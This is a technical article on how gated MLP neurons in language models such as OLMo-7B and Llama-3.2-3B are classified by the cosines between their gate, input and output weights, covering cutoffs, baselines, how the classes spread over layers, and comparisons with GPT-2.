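w_gate = b w_out + √(1 − b²) p
w_in = c w_out + √(1 − c²) q

where p and q are vectors of length 1 orthogonal to w_out. Taking the dot product of the two lines gives

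a = bc + √(1 − b²) √(1 − c²) (p·q)

Since p·q lies between −1 and 1, a can differ from bc by at most √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)). Squaring this condition and collecting terms gives

1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² ≥ 0

The left side is also the determinant of the 3 × 3 matrix of cosines between the vectors. In three or more dimensions the condition is sufficient as well, because p and q can then have any angle between them.

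If each cosine is exactly 0, 1 or −1, there are 27 combinations. Those with exactly two nonzero cosines make the left side −1, so no neuron can have them. Those with three nonzero cosines make it 2abc − 2, which is negative unless abc = 1. This leaves 11 combinations, or seven after merging those that differ only by a sign flip of w_in and w_out. These seven cover the six classes, with orthogonal output appearing twice, once with parallel reading vectors and once with orthogonal ones. Both versions are equally pure, which is a good reason for orthogonal output to have no atypical variant.

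When the reading vectors are orthogonal, a is 0 and the condition becomes

b² + c² ≤ 1

Gerstner and Schütze plot every neuron as a point with b on the horizontal axis and c on the vertical axis. Neurons with orthogonal reading vectors (a = 0) must lie on or inside the circle of radius 1. Pure conditional enrichment is at the top of the circle, pure conditional depletion at the bottom, pure proportional change at the left and right, and pure orthogonal output in the centre. Pure enrichment and depletion are at the corners of the surrounding square, outside the circle. As a moves away from 0, the circle becomes an ellipse stretched along a diagonal of the square, and at a = 1 or −1 only that diagonal is left.

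The circle also limits how strong an atypical enrichment neuron can be. With orthogonal reading vectors, the two cosines with w_out cannot both exceed 0.71. If one is 0.9, the other is at most 0.44, and the neuron falls into a conditional class or the proportional change class.

The inequality also helps check code and published numbers. Any three cosines from the same neuron satisfy it, up to rounding, so a clearly negative left side indicates an error, such as a lost sign or vectors from different neurons. For neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B, the left side is 0.12 with the published signs and −1.64 if the first cosine loses its minus sign.

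### Double checking

Orthogonal directions represent unrelated concepts in the example with *review* and "verb", but they can also represent the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate of a conditional enrichment neuron often tests for the same concept that the neuron amplifies. Several of the neurons they looked at have two very different reading vectors that test for the same concept, which they call double checking.

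The geometry fits in two dimensions. Let the gate vector be (1, 0), the input vector (0, 1) and the concept's direction u = (1, 1). The reading vectors are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with u. Compare this neuron with one whose reading vectors are both (1, 0):

| Stream | Both reading vectors (1, 0) | Reading vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| (2, −2) | 3.52 | −3.52 |
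| (−1, 2) | 0.27 | −0.54 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The first neuron has a strong positive activation wherever the first coordinate is well above zero, which covers half of the plane. The second has one only where both coordinates are positive, which is a quadrant. The stream (2, −2) is at right angles to u and so contains none of the concept, but the first neuron activates as strongly on it as on (2, 2). In more dimensions, the half-plane becomes a half-space and the quadrant becomes the overlap of two half-spaces.

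A neuron that read along u with both vectors would be less selective. The stream (3, −1) has a positive component along u, so that neuron's activation would be 1.61, while the double-checking neuron's is −2.86. A drawback of the double-checking neuron is that it can write the opposite of its usual output when its gate and up values have opposite signs, and quite strongly if the gate value is the positive one.

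Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this extra precision may explain why conditional neurons outnumber unconditional ones. That may be part of the reason, but reading vectors would also tend to be nearly orthogonal by default. Two random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a neuron would look conditional if training gave its gate vector no reason to line up with its input vector. The number of orthogonal pairs is therefore weak evidence of how common double checking is.

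Two vectors can also share a concept at a cosine much lower than 0.71. Among 50,000 random directions in a space of this size, the closest one to a given vector would have a cosine of about 0.07 with it. A token whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with a reading vector would thus probably rank at or near the top of that vector's vocabulary projection. Two reading vectors can both have this cosine with the same token's direction and still be orthogonal, if their remaining parts have a cosine of about −0.1 (by the formula for a, with u in place of w_out). The reverse mistake is also possible, since Gerstner and Schütze found similar vectors that stand for related but different concepts.

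The line between conditional and unconditional neurons is less meaningful as a result. The atypical enrichment neuron whose output is an equal mix is a double-checking neuron that writes the shared direction u. If its output vector tilts towards w_in, to (0.4, 0.92), its cosine with the gate vector drops to 0.4 and it is classified as a conditional enrichment neuron. Gerstner and Schütze note that the conditional neurons in their case studies often behave much like unconditional ones, partly because the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Telling whether a gate adds a separate condition or a second test for the same thing requires looking at what the two reading vectors represent, for instance by projecting both onto the vocabulary. In neuron 29.4180 of OLMo-7B, the two reading vectors have a cosine of −0.03, but "here" is among the top tokens for both.

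## Choosing a cutoff and a baseline

The six classes depend on a single cutoff, since Gerstner and Schütze count a cosine as different from zero when it is above 0.5. They call this cutoff permissive. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, at which only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the input vector. The cutoff is lenient compared with the pure cases, where the cosine is 1, but strict compared with chance, because two unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine below 0.05. One could reasonably choose a lower or higher cutoff, and many neurons would then change class.

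### The six example neurons at other cutoffs

Gerstner and Schütze illustrate their classes with six neurons from the last four layers of OLMo-7B, one per class. They mostly picked neurons whose output vectors stand out clearly in the vocabulary projection, so the cosines need not be far from the cutoff. The table lists the cosines in the order gate–input, gate–output, input–output.

| Neuron | Cosines | Class at 0.4 | Class at 0.5 | Class at 0.6 |
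|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | 0.529, 0.505, 0.706 | enrichment | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| 28.9766 | 0.476, 0.412, 0.598 | enrichment | conditional enrichment | orthogonal output |
| 31.9634 | −0.716, 0.722, −0.854 | depletion | depletion | depletion |
| 29.10900 | 0.499, −0.499, −0.578 | depletion | conditional depletion | orthogonal output |
| 30.10972 | −0.454, 0.581, −0.418 | depletion | proportional change | orthogonal output |
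| 29.4180 | −0.027, −0.406, 0.067 | proportional change | orthogonal output | orthogonal output |

Four of the six neurons change class when the cutoff drops to 0.4, and four change when it rises to 0.6. Only 31.9634 keeps its class throughout. Two neurons are very close to the cutoff. 29.10900 becomes a depletion neuron at a cutoff of 0.49, and 28.4737 becomes a conditional enrichment neuron at 0.51.

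Moving 28.9766 from conditional enrichment to enrichment changes little, since its output vector points along its input vector in both classes. The cutoff matters more for neuron 30.10972. With a cutoff of 0.5, it is described as writing along its gate direction by an amount that the input vector sets, and with 0.4, as removing what it reads.

Six neurons from the last layers are too few to estimate how much of the whole model would change class at a different cutoff. Once the cosines are saved, it takes seconds to classify every neuron at 0.4 and 0.6 as well and count how many change class. Conclusions based on the size of a class are much safer if that size barely changes between those cutoffs than if it doubles.

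### What unrelated vectors would give

To judge whether a cosine is large, we need to know what chance would produce. Let u and v be two vectors of length 1 with independent random directions in d dimensions. Rotating the space doesn't change their cosine, so we can rotate it until v = (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. Its average is 0, because u and −u are equally likely. The squares of the d coordinates of u add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of u₁² is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

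1/√d = 1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

For random vectors, a cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from zero and a cosine of 0.3 is 19. The probability that a random cosine exceeds t in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dt²/2), which for t = 0.3 is about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰. If all 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B had random vectors, the largest cosine between an input vector and its own output vector would be about 0.07.

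So a cosine can be far too large to be due to chance and still count as "near zero" in the six-class scheme. Neuron 29.4180, the example of orthogonal output, has a cosine of −0.406 between its gate and output vectors, which is 26 standard deviations from zero.

### A baseline from the same layer

Independent random vectors are a weak baseline because trained vectors don't spread evenly over the residual stream. If most vectors in a layer are concentrated in the same few directions, reading and output vectors will have sizeable cosines even when they come from different neurons.

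The same problem arises with layer outputs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that consecutive layers often write partly opposite vectors to the residual stream, and they counted any cosine below −0.1 as a correction. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, −0.1 is about six standard deviations from zero. When they instead drew the two vectors independently from the layers' real outputs, the standard deviation of the cosine rose to 0.033, as it would be for random vectors in about 900 dimensions, and −0.1 became a three-sigma event. Dam and Gopalakrishnan, studying the same effect, removed five dominant coordinates and each layer's average output before computing cosines. In two of their models, Phi-3-mini and ProSparse-7B, the sign of the mean cosine depended on whether they subtracted that average.

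The same could happen with weights. Scale all vectors to length 1, and let A be the average of r rᵀ over a layer's reading vectors r, and B the average of o oᵀ over its output vectors o. For a reading vector and an output vector picked independently, the average squared cosine is

tr(AB)

which is 1/d if both sets are spread evenly. Suppose instead that every vector has half of its squared length spread over the same 100 dimensions and the other half over all 4,096. The square root of tr(AB) is then about 0.052, and a cosine of 0.3 is about six typical deviations from zero instead of 19.

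A better baseline therefore pairs each neuron's input vector with the output vector of another neuron in the same layer. This keeps all the directions that the layer's weights share and breaks only the link between a neuron's own vectors. A layer of OLMo-7B has about 121 million such mismatched pairs, and one matrix product gives all of them:

```
for each layer:
    R = input vectors, scaled to length 1    # one row per neuron
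    O = output vectors, scaled to length 1   # one row per neuron
    C = R @ O.T      # C[i, j]: input vector of i with output vector of j
    own  = diagonal of C
    null = absolute values of all other entries of C
    compare each |own[i]| with the percentiles of null
```

Replacing the input vectors with the gate vectors gives the baseline for the gate–output cosine. If the cutoff is the 99.9th percentile of the mismatched pairs' cosines, about 11 of a layer's 11,008 neurons would exceed it by chance.

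The absolute values matter because of the free choice of sign. Flipping both a neuron's input and output vectors leaves its own input–output cosine unchanged, but reverses the cosine between its input vector and another neuron's output vector. Suppose every input and output vector in a layer has a cosine of 0.5 with one shared direction, up to these flips, and the vectors are otherwise unrelated. Every neuron's own cosine is then about 0.25. The mismatched cosines are about 0.25 or −0.25 equally often, so they average zero, and the shared direction doesn't show up in the average.

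In this example, a cosine of 0.25 is ordinary for the layer, but each neuron still writes partly along a direction it reads, and thousands of them doing so could have a large combined effect. The shuffled baseline identifies neurons whose input and output weights match better than the layer's weights do in general, but it can't show that the other neurons don't write along the directions they read.

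No published study appears to have applied this baseline to the three vectors of a gated neuron. In the closest work, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) looked for later units that compensate when an important neuron is disturbed. In each of four models, they found the one or two neurons that carry most of the signal for whether a statement is true. They scored each later unit by the cosine between such a neuron's output vector and the unit's reading weights, expressed in standard deviations relative to 2,000 random readers in the unit's layer. They then intervened on the neurons and measured how strongly each later unit responded. The rank correlation between the weight score and the measured response was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model.

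This is encouraging for weight cosines, but the score predicts only the size of the response, and it tracks the later unit's contribution in the undisturbed model about as well. The score also compares neurons in different layers, whereas the six classes compare the weights within a single neuron.

Other studies have used similar baselines for other parts of the model. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares the embedding matrix with the unembedding matrix, then shuffles the pairing of tokens with rows, which preserves the geometry of each matrix. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) compares an attention head's output with the vector from its own position and with one from a randomly chosen earlier position, and reports the average difference. According to the paper, this controls for only some of the shared directions.

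The baseline in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also accounts for the model's activations. Before any weighting, pairs of random matrices had an average overlap of 0.14, on a measure that is 1 for identical matrices. Unrelated matrices can overlap more when the residual stream occupies few dimensions, so the paper weights the random matrices by the directions the stream uses. One could weight neuron vectors the same way, but that requires running the model on text.

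### What "orthogonal output" means

In OLMo-7B, 55% of all neurons count as orthogonal output. In the plot of gate–output against input–output cosines, Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster around the origin, where neurons that write in directions unrelated to what they read would fall. Many orthogonal output neurons belong to clusters centred above or below the horizontal axis, so their output vectors lean towards or away from their input vectors, but by less than the cutoff requires.

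We can measure this without a cutoff by asking how much of the output vector lies in the plane of the two reading vectors. With a, b and c again standing for the gate–input, gate–output and input–output cosines, the share of its squared length in that plane is

(b² + c² − 2abc) / (1 − a²)

A random output vector would have a share of 2/d, or 0.05%. The share is 17% for neuron 29.4180, more than 300 times as much. It is between 37% and 39% for 28.9766, 29.10900 and 30.10972, which belong to three different classes, 52% for 28.4737, and 75% for 31.9634. The share ignores signs, so it cannot replace the classes, but it measures how much a neuron writes back into the directions it reads.

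The share can reach 100% even for an orthogonal output neuron. If the reading vectors are 122 degrees apart and the output vector lies exactly halfway between them, its cosine with each is 0.48. Both cosines fall below the cutoff, yet the output lies entirely in the plane of the reading vectors. Real neurons rarely have reading vectors this far apart. With orthogonal reading vectors, which are much more common, an orthogonal output neuron can still have up to half of its output in the plane.

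The label therefore means only that neither reading vector accounts for more than a quarter of the output's squared length. The neuron may still write along its input directions, and its output may be related in meaning to what it detects.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan split neurons into strengthening and weakening using only the sign of a dot product, so they need no cutoff. They chose this dot product because it appears in the formula for how an MLP layer responds to a small change in its input. However, a weakly aligned neuron gets the same label as a strongly aligned one with the same sign. With random vectors, half of all neurons would be strengthening, so the 53% at the low end of their range is only a little above chance, while the 91% at the high end is far above it.

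### Classes, distributions and scatter plots

Gerstner and Schütze report their cosines as class counts per layer, box plots of each cosine per layer, and scatter plots with one dot per neuron.

Class counts are compact and easy to compare between models, but they can exaggerate small differences. If the input–output cosines in one layer have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31% of its neurons pass the 0.5 cutoff. In a layer with a mean of 0.55, 69% do, so the share more than doubles although the average cosine is only 0.1 higher. This matters in practice because there is no obvious gap at 0.5. In Gerstner and Schütze's plots, the main cluster extends across the line between conditional enrichment and orthogonal output. Patrawala and colleagues, by contrast, could place their cutoff at −0.1 because their cosines formed two groups, around −0.2 and 0.1, with a valley between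 them.

A much higher cutoff, such as 0.9, would not solve the problem, because it would leave almost every neuron in the orthogonal output class. Gurnee and colleagues found that the corresponding cosine in GPT-2 stays roughly between −0.8 and 0.8, and Gerstner and Schütze's main cluster is also well short of 1.

Box plots need no cutoff and are the best way to see whether the typical cosine rises or falls with depth. However, they hide separate clusters. A layer with half of its neurons near 0.4 and half near −0.4 has the same median and the same box as a layer spread evenly from −0.8 to 0.8. Some layers of OLMo have one cluster above zero and another below. Box plots also show each cosine separately, so they don't show whether the same neurons have large values of both. If a fifth of a layer's neurons have a large gate–output cosine and a fifth have a large input–output cosine, these could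 be the same neurons, which would be enrichment or depletion neurons, or entirely different ones, which would be conditional and proportional change neurons.

Scatter plots show the three cosines together, with the third as the colour of the dot. Gerstner and Schütze used them to notice that the cluster at the origin was missing. With 11,008 dots, the dense regions merge into a solid patch, and a few dozen outliers can look as important as thousands of neurons in the middle. A density map, which colours each region by the number of neurons in it, avoids this. The left and right halves of the plot differ only by the sign of the gate–output cosine, which is arbitrary, so a lopsided plot is not meaningful unless the signs are fixed first. Plotting the absolute value of this cosine combines the two halves. Each layer also needs its own plot, which makes it hard to compare twelve models this way.

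When relating a neuron's weights to another property, it is usually best to keep the cosine as a number, so that the result doesn't depend on which side of a cutoff such as 0.5 each neuron falls. Gerstner and Schütze do this in GLUScope when they correlate the input–output cosine with how often the gate value is positive. Their example code computes this correlation within one layer at a time, so differences between layers can't create it.

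## How the classes are spread over layers, from GPT-2 to Llama, Mistral and OLMo

Gated language models follow a broadly similar pattern across layers. In the early-middle layers, many neurons write along their input vector, and nearly all of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Towards the end, the typical input–output cosine falls below zero. In GPT-2, whose neurons have no gate, the neurons with the most strongly opposed input and output vectors were near the start. Layers are numbered from 0.

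### GPT-2, Pythia and GPT-J

Elhage and colleagues remarked in 2021 that neurons with a strongly negative cosine might delete information. Kearney found such neurons while studying which neurons pass information to one another, in the MIT master's thesis *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (2023). Kearney compared the output vector of every neuron in GPT-2 Medium and in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, with the reading vectors of the neurons in every layer.

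In most layers, neurons' output vectors best matched reading vectors in the same layer, whose neurons have already read the stream by the time the output arrives. If neurons wrote mainly for the next few layers, the best matches should be there instead, and the match should fade with distance. Many of the same-layer matches were between a neuron's own reading and output vectors. Kearney called a neuron a "preserve" neuron if these two vectors point the same way, which corresponds to enrichment, and an "erase" neuron if they point in opposite ways, which corresponds to depletion.

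Taking the best match in a layer inflates the cosines somewhat. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons per layer and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, so the best of 4,096 random matches would have an absolute cosine of about 0.12. Kearney's plots of alignments across the network include only output vectors with a match of at least 0.4, far above that level.

In Kearney's explanation, the residual stream is a memory with limited room. Erase neurons clear out information the model no longer needs. Preserve neurons protect a feature from the small disturbances that other neurons cause when they write in directions not quite orthogonal to it.

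Kearney picked a few neurons from layer 1 of GPT-2, which seemed to have the highest share of both erase and preserve neurons, and ran the model on the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English prose. For each neuron, Kearney measured the residual stream's component along the neuron's reading vector before the MLP layer and again after adding only that neuron's output. The erase neurons narrowed the distribution of this component and moved it towards zero. The preserve neurons widened it, often giving it two peaks, perhaps because the direction encodes a yes-or-no feature.

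Kearney also correlated the component before the MLP with what the whole layer writes along the same direction. For the preserve neurons, this correlation was high, but it vanished or turned negative once Kearney left out the neuron's own contribution. For the erase neurons, it was modest and rose substantially without that contribution. Part of this change is arithmetic, since a neuron that writes along its own reading vector always pushes the correlation up or down, depending on its sign. The size of the change is more informative, because it means one neuron out of 4,096 can offset or outweigh the rest of the layer along its direction. But the sample was small and came from a single layer.

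*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports the cosine itself, between each neuron's reading and output vectors, for GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M, a small model from another family. The values stay within about ±0.8, so even the most opposed vectors are only about 143 degrees apart. Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron's cosine with its activation frequency, the share of 100 million tokens on which its activation was above zero. Almost all neurons with a very high frequency had nearly opposite reading and output vectors, and most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they did not fully understand.

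One possible explanation is that a GELU neuron that is on for nearly every token is almost linear, because GELU(z) is close to z when z is well above zero. Suppose a neuron has a reading vector w of length 1, a bias of 1 and the output vector −0.5w. If the residual stream's component along w is 1, 2 or 3, the neuron's activation is about 2, 3 or 4, and adding its output leaves a component of about 0, 0.5 or 1. This halves the spread of the values and moves their centre from 2 to 0.5, much as Kearney's erase neurons do. Such a neuron damps a direction on almost every token, regardless of what the direction represents.

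Gerstner and Schütze later summarised the GPT-2 result as depletion neurons appearing mostly in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues made a narrower claim, about only the neurons that are active very often, so neurons with opposed vectors that rarely activate could be in any layer.

### The layer profile of Llama-3.2-3B

In their 2025 study, Gerstner and Schütze applied the six classes to twelve gated models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2 (1B and 3B), OLMo (1B and 7B), Qwen2.5 (0.5B and 7B), Mistral-7B and Yi-6B. They describe Llama-3.2-3B in the most detail because its results are representative of the general trends.

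In this model, 25% of the neurons are input manipulators, meaning they belong to one of the five classes that write along a direction they read. The share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11 of the model's 28. If all five layers were at 50%, the other 23 would average about 20%. More than 80% of the input manipulators are conditional enrichment neurons, so that class makes up at least a fifth of all the model's neurons.

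The peak does not depend on the 0.5 cutoff, because the median input–output cosine is also highest in the early-middle layers. The median then falls below zero, so most neurons in the late layers write at least slightly against their input vector. Gerstner and Schütze found this rise and fall in the other models too.

The median cosine in the late layers can be negative even when few of the neurons there are depletion neurons. OLMo-7B has 847 depletion neurons, including the atypical ones, and even if all of them were in the last three layers, they would make up only 2.6% of the neurons there. Conditional depletion neurons make up another 3.5% of the whole model, but many of them are in the middle layers. Most late neurons with a negative cosine therefore fall short of the cutoff and count as orthogonal output or proportional change.

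The other two cosines vary less with depth. The gate–input cosine is close to zero for most neurons in every layer, so most neurons have two distinct reading vectors throughout the model. The median absolute gate–output cosine is also fairly close to zero, but the values spread out widely in the early-middle layers and again in the last few. Proportional change neurons appear in both ranges, and depletion neurons also appear in the last few layers.

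Scatter plots of single layers show the change in the last layers more clearly than the medians do. In the middle layers, one large cluster lies well above the horizontal axis, where the input–output cosine is positive. In many models, thin "arms" extend from it towards the regions of proportional change and depletion. In layers 25 to 27 of Llama-3.2-3B, the large cluster moves below the axis, and a second cluster appears in the bottom corners, close to pure depletion. The neurons in this second cluster have gate, up and down projection vectors that lie roughly along one line. In some of the other models, the last layer also has a group near pure conditional enrichment, which does not follow the downward shift of the large cluster.

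### OLMo, Yi and Mistral

In OLMo-7B, 45% of the neurons write along a direction they read, compared with 25% in Llama-3.2-3B. The OLMo-7B figure is made up of conditional enrichment (34.5%), proportional change (6.8%) and conditional depletion (3.5%). Counting all variants, neurons with an input–output cosine above 0.5 outnumber those with one below −0.5 by about nine to one. The two models differ in size, training data and normalisation, so it is hard to say why OLMo-7B's share is so much higher.

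The table converts the layer numbers from Gerstner and Schütze and from Gurnee and colleagues to relative depth, which is how far through the model a layer lies. This makes layers easier to compare between models.

| Model | Pattern | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (no gate) | most of the very frequently active neurons with opposed vectors | first quarter of 24 | 0–25% |
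| Llama-3.2-3B | up to half of neurons write along a reading direction | 7–11 of 28 | 25–43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | new cluster close to depletion | 25–27 of 28 | 89–100% |
| Yi-6B | 68% conditional enrichment | 0 of 32 | 0–3% |
| Yi-6B | about 25% conditional enrichment in each layer | 11–17 of 32 | 34–56% |
| OLMo-1B | 17% conditional depletion | 9 of 16 | 56–63% |

Yi-6B has the most unusual start. More than two thirds of the neurons in its first layer are conditional enrichment neurons, the layers just after it have almost none, and the share rises again in the middle layers. The OLMo models also have many conditional enrichment neurons from the first layer on. The first layer generally varies more between models than any other part of the profile.

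The input to the first MLP layer contains little more than the token's embedding and the output of one round of attention, so the layer's neurons may be adding detail to the embedding. Gurnee and colleagues found that GPT-2 neurons that respond to one particular word or word piece occur mostly in the first two layers, and they describe these neurons as an "extended" embedding with more capacity than the embedding matrix alone. No one has shown that Yi's first layer does the same, but it would be a natural place to look.

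The OLMo models also have a sizeable group of conditional depletion neurons, which many other models lack. These neurons tend to appear in the middle-to-late layers, shortly after the layers where conditional enrichment neurons are common. They are most common in layer 9 of OLMo-1B, where they make up 1,418 of the 8,192 neurons. This order might mean that some layers remove what earlier layers added. The cosines can't establish this because they only compare weights within a single neuron. Comparing the output vectors of the enrichment neurons with the input vectors of the later depletion neurons, as Kearney did for whole layers of GPT-2, would be a first test and would still need only the weights.

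Gerstner and Schütze plot the results for Mistral-7B but give no numbers in the text. They include it among the models where conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers and the last layers tend towards depletion. They note an early start in Yi and the OLMo models, but no similar exception for Mistral.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that most neurons in the middle layers of their ten models are strengthening neurons, which partly supports the middle of the profile. The two results are not fully independent, because both sets of models include Llama, Mistral and OLMo.

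### Early enrichment and late sharpening

Gerstner and Schütze connect this profile with two earlier accounts of what models do at different depths. The first, a 2023 study of factual recall by Geva and colleagues, found that when a sentence mentions a subject such as a company or a country, early MLP layers add related attributes to the stream at the subject's position. Later attention layers extract the attribute the sentence requires. Geva and colleagues call the first step enrichment, and the name of the neuron class echoes theirs.

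The second account comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), which divides a model's layers into "stages of inference". In the feature engineering stage, which covers the early-middle layers, the model builds up features of the text. In the residual sharpening stage, near the end, it removes features it doesn't directly need to predict the next token.

Gerstner and Schütze propose that conditional enrichment neurons perform much of the feature engineering stage and that depletion neurons contribute to residual sharpening. Each class appears in roughly the same layers as its proposed stage, and the geometry is consistent with the proposal. Enrichment neurons in the middle layers typically have an input–output cosine well below 1, so they add something beyond what they read, possibly a related concept.

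Neuron 4.10995 of OLMo-7B, a conditional enrichment neuron in layer 4, shows what this might look like. It activates on *Massachusetts*. In terms of token embeddings, its gate vector points towards *Massachusetts* and *Boston*, its input vector away from *Boston* and its output vector away from both. If the stream points towards *Boston*, the gate value is positive and the input value negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector, which adds a mixture of *Massachusetts* and *Boston* to the stream. Gerstner and Schütze list several neurons of this kind in layer 4, for example for *Egypt*, *Italy* and *Denmark*. They did not select these neurons systematically, and chose them partly because they respond to particular names, so the list can't be used to estimate how many of the model's 121,673 conditional enrichment neurons behave this way.

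The paper does not test the explanation and leaves the ablation experiments that could do so for future work. So far the evidence is mainly that a class of neurons and a stage of processing occur at similar depths. This alone is weak support, because many other things change between early and late layers.

Neurons of the same class also seem to do different things at different depths. In their case studies from the last four layers, Gerstner and Schütze found that the enrichment and conditional enrichment neurons write the same concept they read, such as *review* or *well*. These neurons appear to reinforce a prediction the model has already formed. Classifying by weights puts a neuron that adds *Boston* to *Massachusetts* in the same class as one that makes *well* more likely after *Oh*, although only the first adds related information.

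Kearney's explanation for preserve neurons would predict much the same cosines in the middle layers. If the stream holds many features in overlapping directions, the model needs to refresh those it will use later, and a neuron that does this also writes along its input vector. The two explanations differ on the part of the output vector at right angles to the input vector. Under enrichment, this part should represent related concepts, such as Boston for Massachusetts. If the neuron only refreshes a feature, this part should be small or unrelated to what the neuron reads. Judging by the cosines, it is usually large, which slightly favours enrichment. Working out what it represents would take a vocabulary projection or activation data for a random sample of neurons.

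Another difficulty is that conditional enrichment neurons may slightly weaken their input direction on most tokens, where their gates are closed, and amplify it on only a few. That is compatible with enrichment as Geva and colleagues describe it, if the amplification happens at the subject's position. Measuring whether the gates of conditional enrichment neurons in the early-middle layers open more often on the last token of a name than on other tokens could test this without removing any neurons.

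### Why GPT-2 looks different

Gerstner and Schütze conclude from the contrast with GPT-2 that the internal structure of gated models is quite different from that of older ones. They also point to OPT, an older model with ReLU neurons, in which some early neurons detect specific tokens and then suppress them. That finding comes from activations and predictions, so these neurons may or may not count as depletion neurons when classified by their weights.

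Part of the contrast may come from what the studies measured. Gurnee and colleagues located the neurons that are active most of the time, while Gerstner and Schütze classified all neurons by their weights. Their results are compatible with cosines also shifting towards negative values in GPT-2's late layers. Neurons whose output vectors suppress a set of tokens also become much more common in GPT-2's last layers.

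In GPT-2, neurons with opposed input and output vectors tend to activate frequently. Gerstner and Schütze found a similar relation in OLMo-7B, where the input–output cosine correlates negatively with how often the gate value is positive. Both kinds of model therefore seem to have neurons that weaken a direction on a large share of tokens, though these neurons may be concentrated at different depths.

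Comparing the models also rules out some simple explanations for the early position of these neurons in GPT-2:

- Pythia-160M uses rotary position embeddings where GPT-2 uses absolute ones, has no dropout and does not share one matrix between embedding and unembedding. It still resembles GPT-2, so none of these features is necessary for the pattern.
- OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B use LayerNorm, as GPT-2 does, but have the gated profile. LayerNorm alone is therefore not enough to produce the GPT-2 pattern.
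- Qwen2.5-0.5B is close in size to GPT-2 Medium, which has 410 million parameters, and Gerstner and Schütze report the same general trends for it as for the larger models. Small size alone can't be the reason either.

The gate remains a plausible cause, along with the bias terms and the amount and kind of training data. GPT-2's neurons have a learned bias that can keep a neuron active on almost every token, while most gated models have no bias in their MLP layers. A gated neuron can still act as an almost linear damper if its gate vector aligns with a direction present in the residual stream on nearly every token, but the early layers may not have such a direction yet. This explanation is speculative and would not account for the drift in the last layers.

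*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), a paper on how gates affect training, notes that there is still little theoretical understanding of why gated layers work well. The most direct test would be to train two small models on the same data, one with GELU and one with SwiGLU neurons, and compare their input–output cosines layer by layer. Shazeer's comparison of activation functions had this design but measured only prediction error and downstream scores.

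### Newer models and training checkpoints

No published study appears to have repeated the six-class count on models newer than those twelve. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* lists Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the current models that use SwiGLU. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so a single layer contains many separate MLPs. The cosines for their neurons are no harder to compute than in Llama, but the share of a class in a layer becomes ambiguous, because a count over all experts weights a rarely used expert the same as one that processes much of the text. Correcting for this requires data on how the router distributes tokens.

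No one appears to have followed the classes through training either, although Gerstner and Schütze said in 2025 that they planned to. The closest study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), uses activations. It examined five GPT-2 Small models, trained from different random starting points, at 25%, 50% and 75% of training. It looked for universal neurons, whose activations over five million tokens closely match those of some neuron in another model. A neuron counted as universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another model exceeded its best correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's layer by more than 0.5.

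The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.6% and then 5.7%. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The middle layers were less stable, and layers 3 to 5 changed the most.

If the six classes developed in the same way as universal neurons, their spread over layers would be largely in place after a quarter of training, and the early-middle layers would settle last. The analogy is loose because universal neurons are a small minority, GPT-2 has no gates, and two neurons can respond to the same text while writing in different directions. Nandan and colleagues also did not compute input–output cosines, and a neuron could keep its activation pattern while its output vector changes direction.

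The developers of OLMo also release checkpoints from during training, which would allow a direct study of how the distribution of classes over layers develops. Computing the cosines takes less than a minute per model, so fifty checkpoints would take under an hour, excluding downloads. The results would show whether the wave of conditional enrichment starts in the layers where it ends up. They would also show whether the cosines in the late layers start around zero, as with random weights, and turn negative only after the earlier layers have taken shape.

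## Checking a neuron's class against the text that activates it

The three cosines determine how a neuron would change the residual stream for any pair of gate and input values, but finding out which pairs occur requires running the model on text. Gerstner and Schütze examined both the weights and the activating texts for six example neurons from OLMo-7B. For five of them, the texts with the strongest activations fit what the weights suggest. The sixth, depletion neuron 31.9634, is most interpretable when its gate and input values have a combination of signs that a search for the largest activations would miss.

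### Writing down a prediction

The check starts by projecting all three weight vectors onto the vocabulary, because a neuron's class doesn't show what its directions mean. The lowest-scoring tokens are as informative as the highest-scoring ones. If "these" is at the bottom of the list for a gate vector, the gate value rises when the residual stream points away from the direction for "these".

In early layers, the embedding matrix often works better than the unembedding matrix for interpreting a neuron's weights. Neuron 4.6517 of OLMo-7B, for example, activates on "Ireland". Gerstner and Schütze found a clear link to Ireland only in its gate vector when they used the unembedding matrix, but "Ireland" was among the top tokens of all three vectors when they used the embedding matrix.

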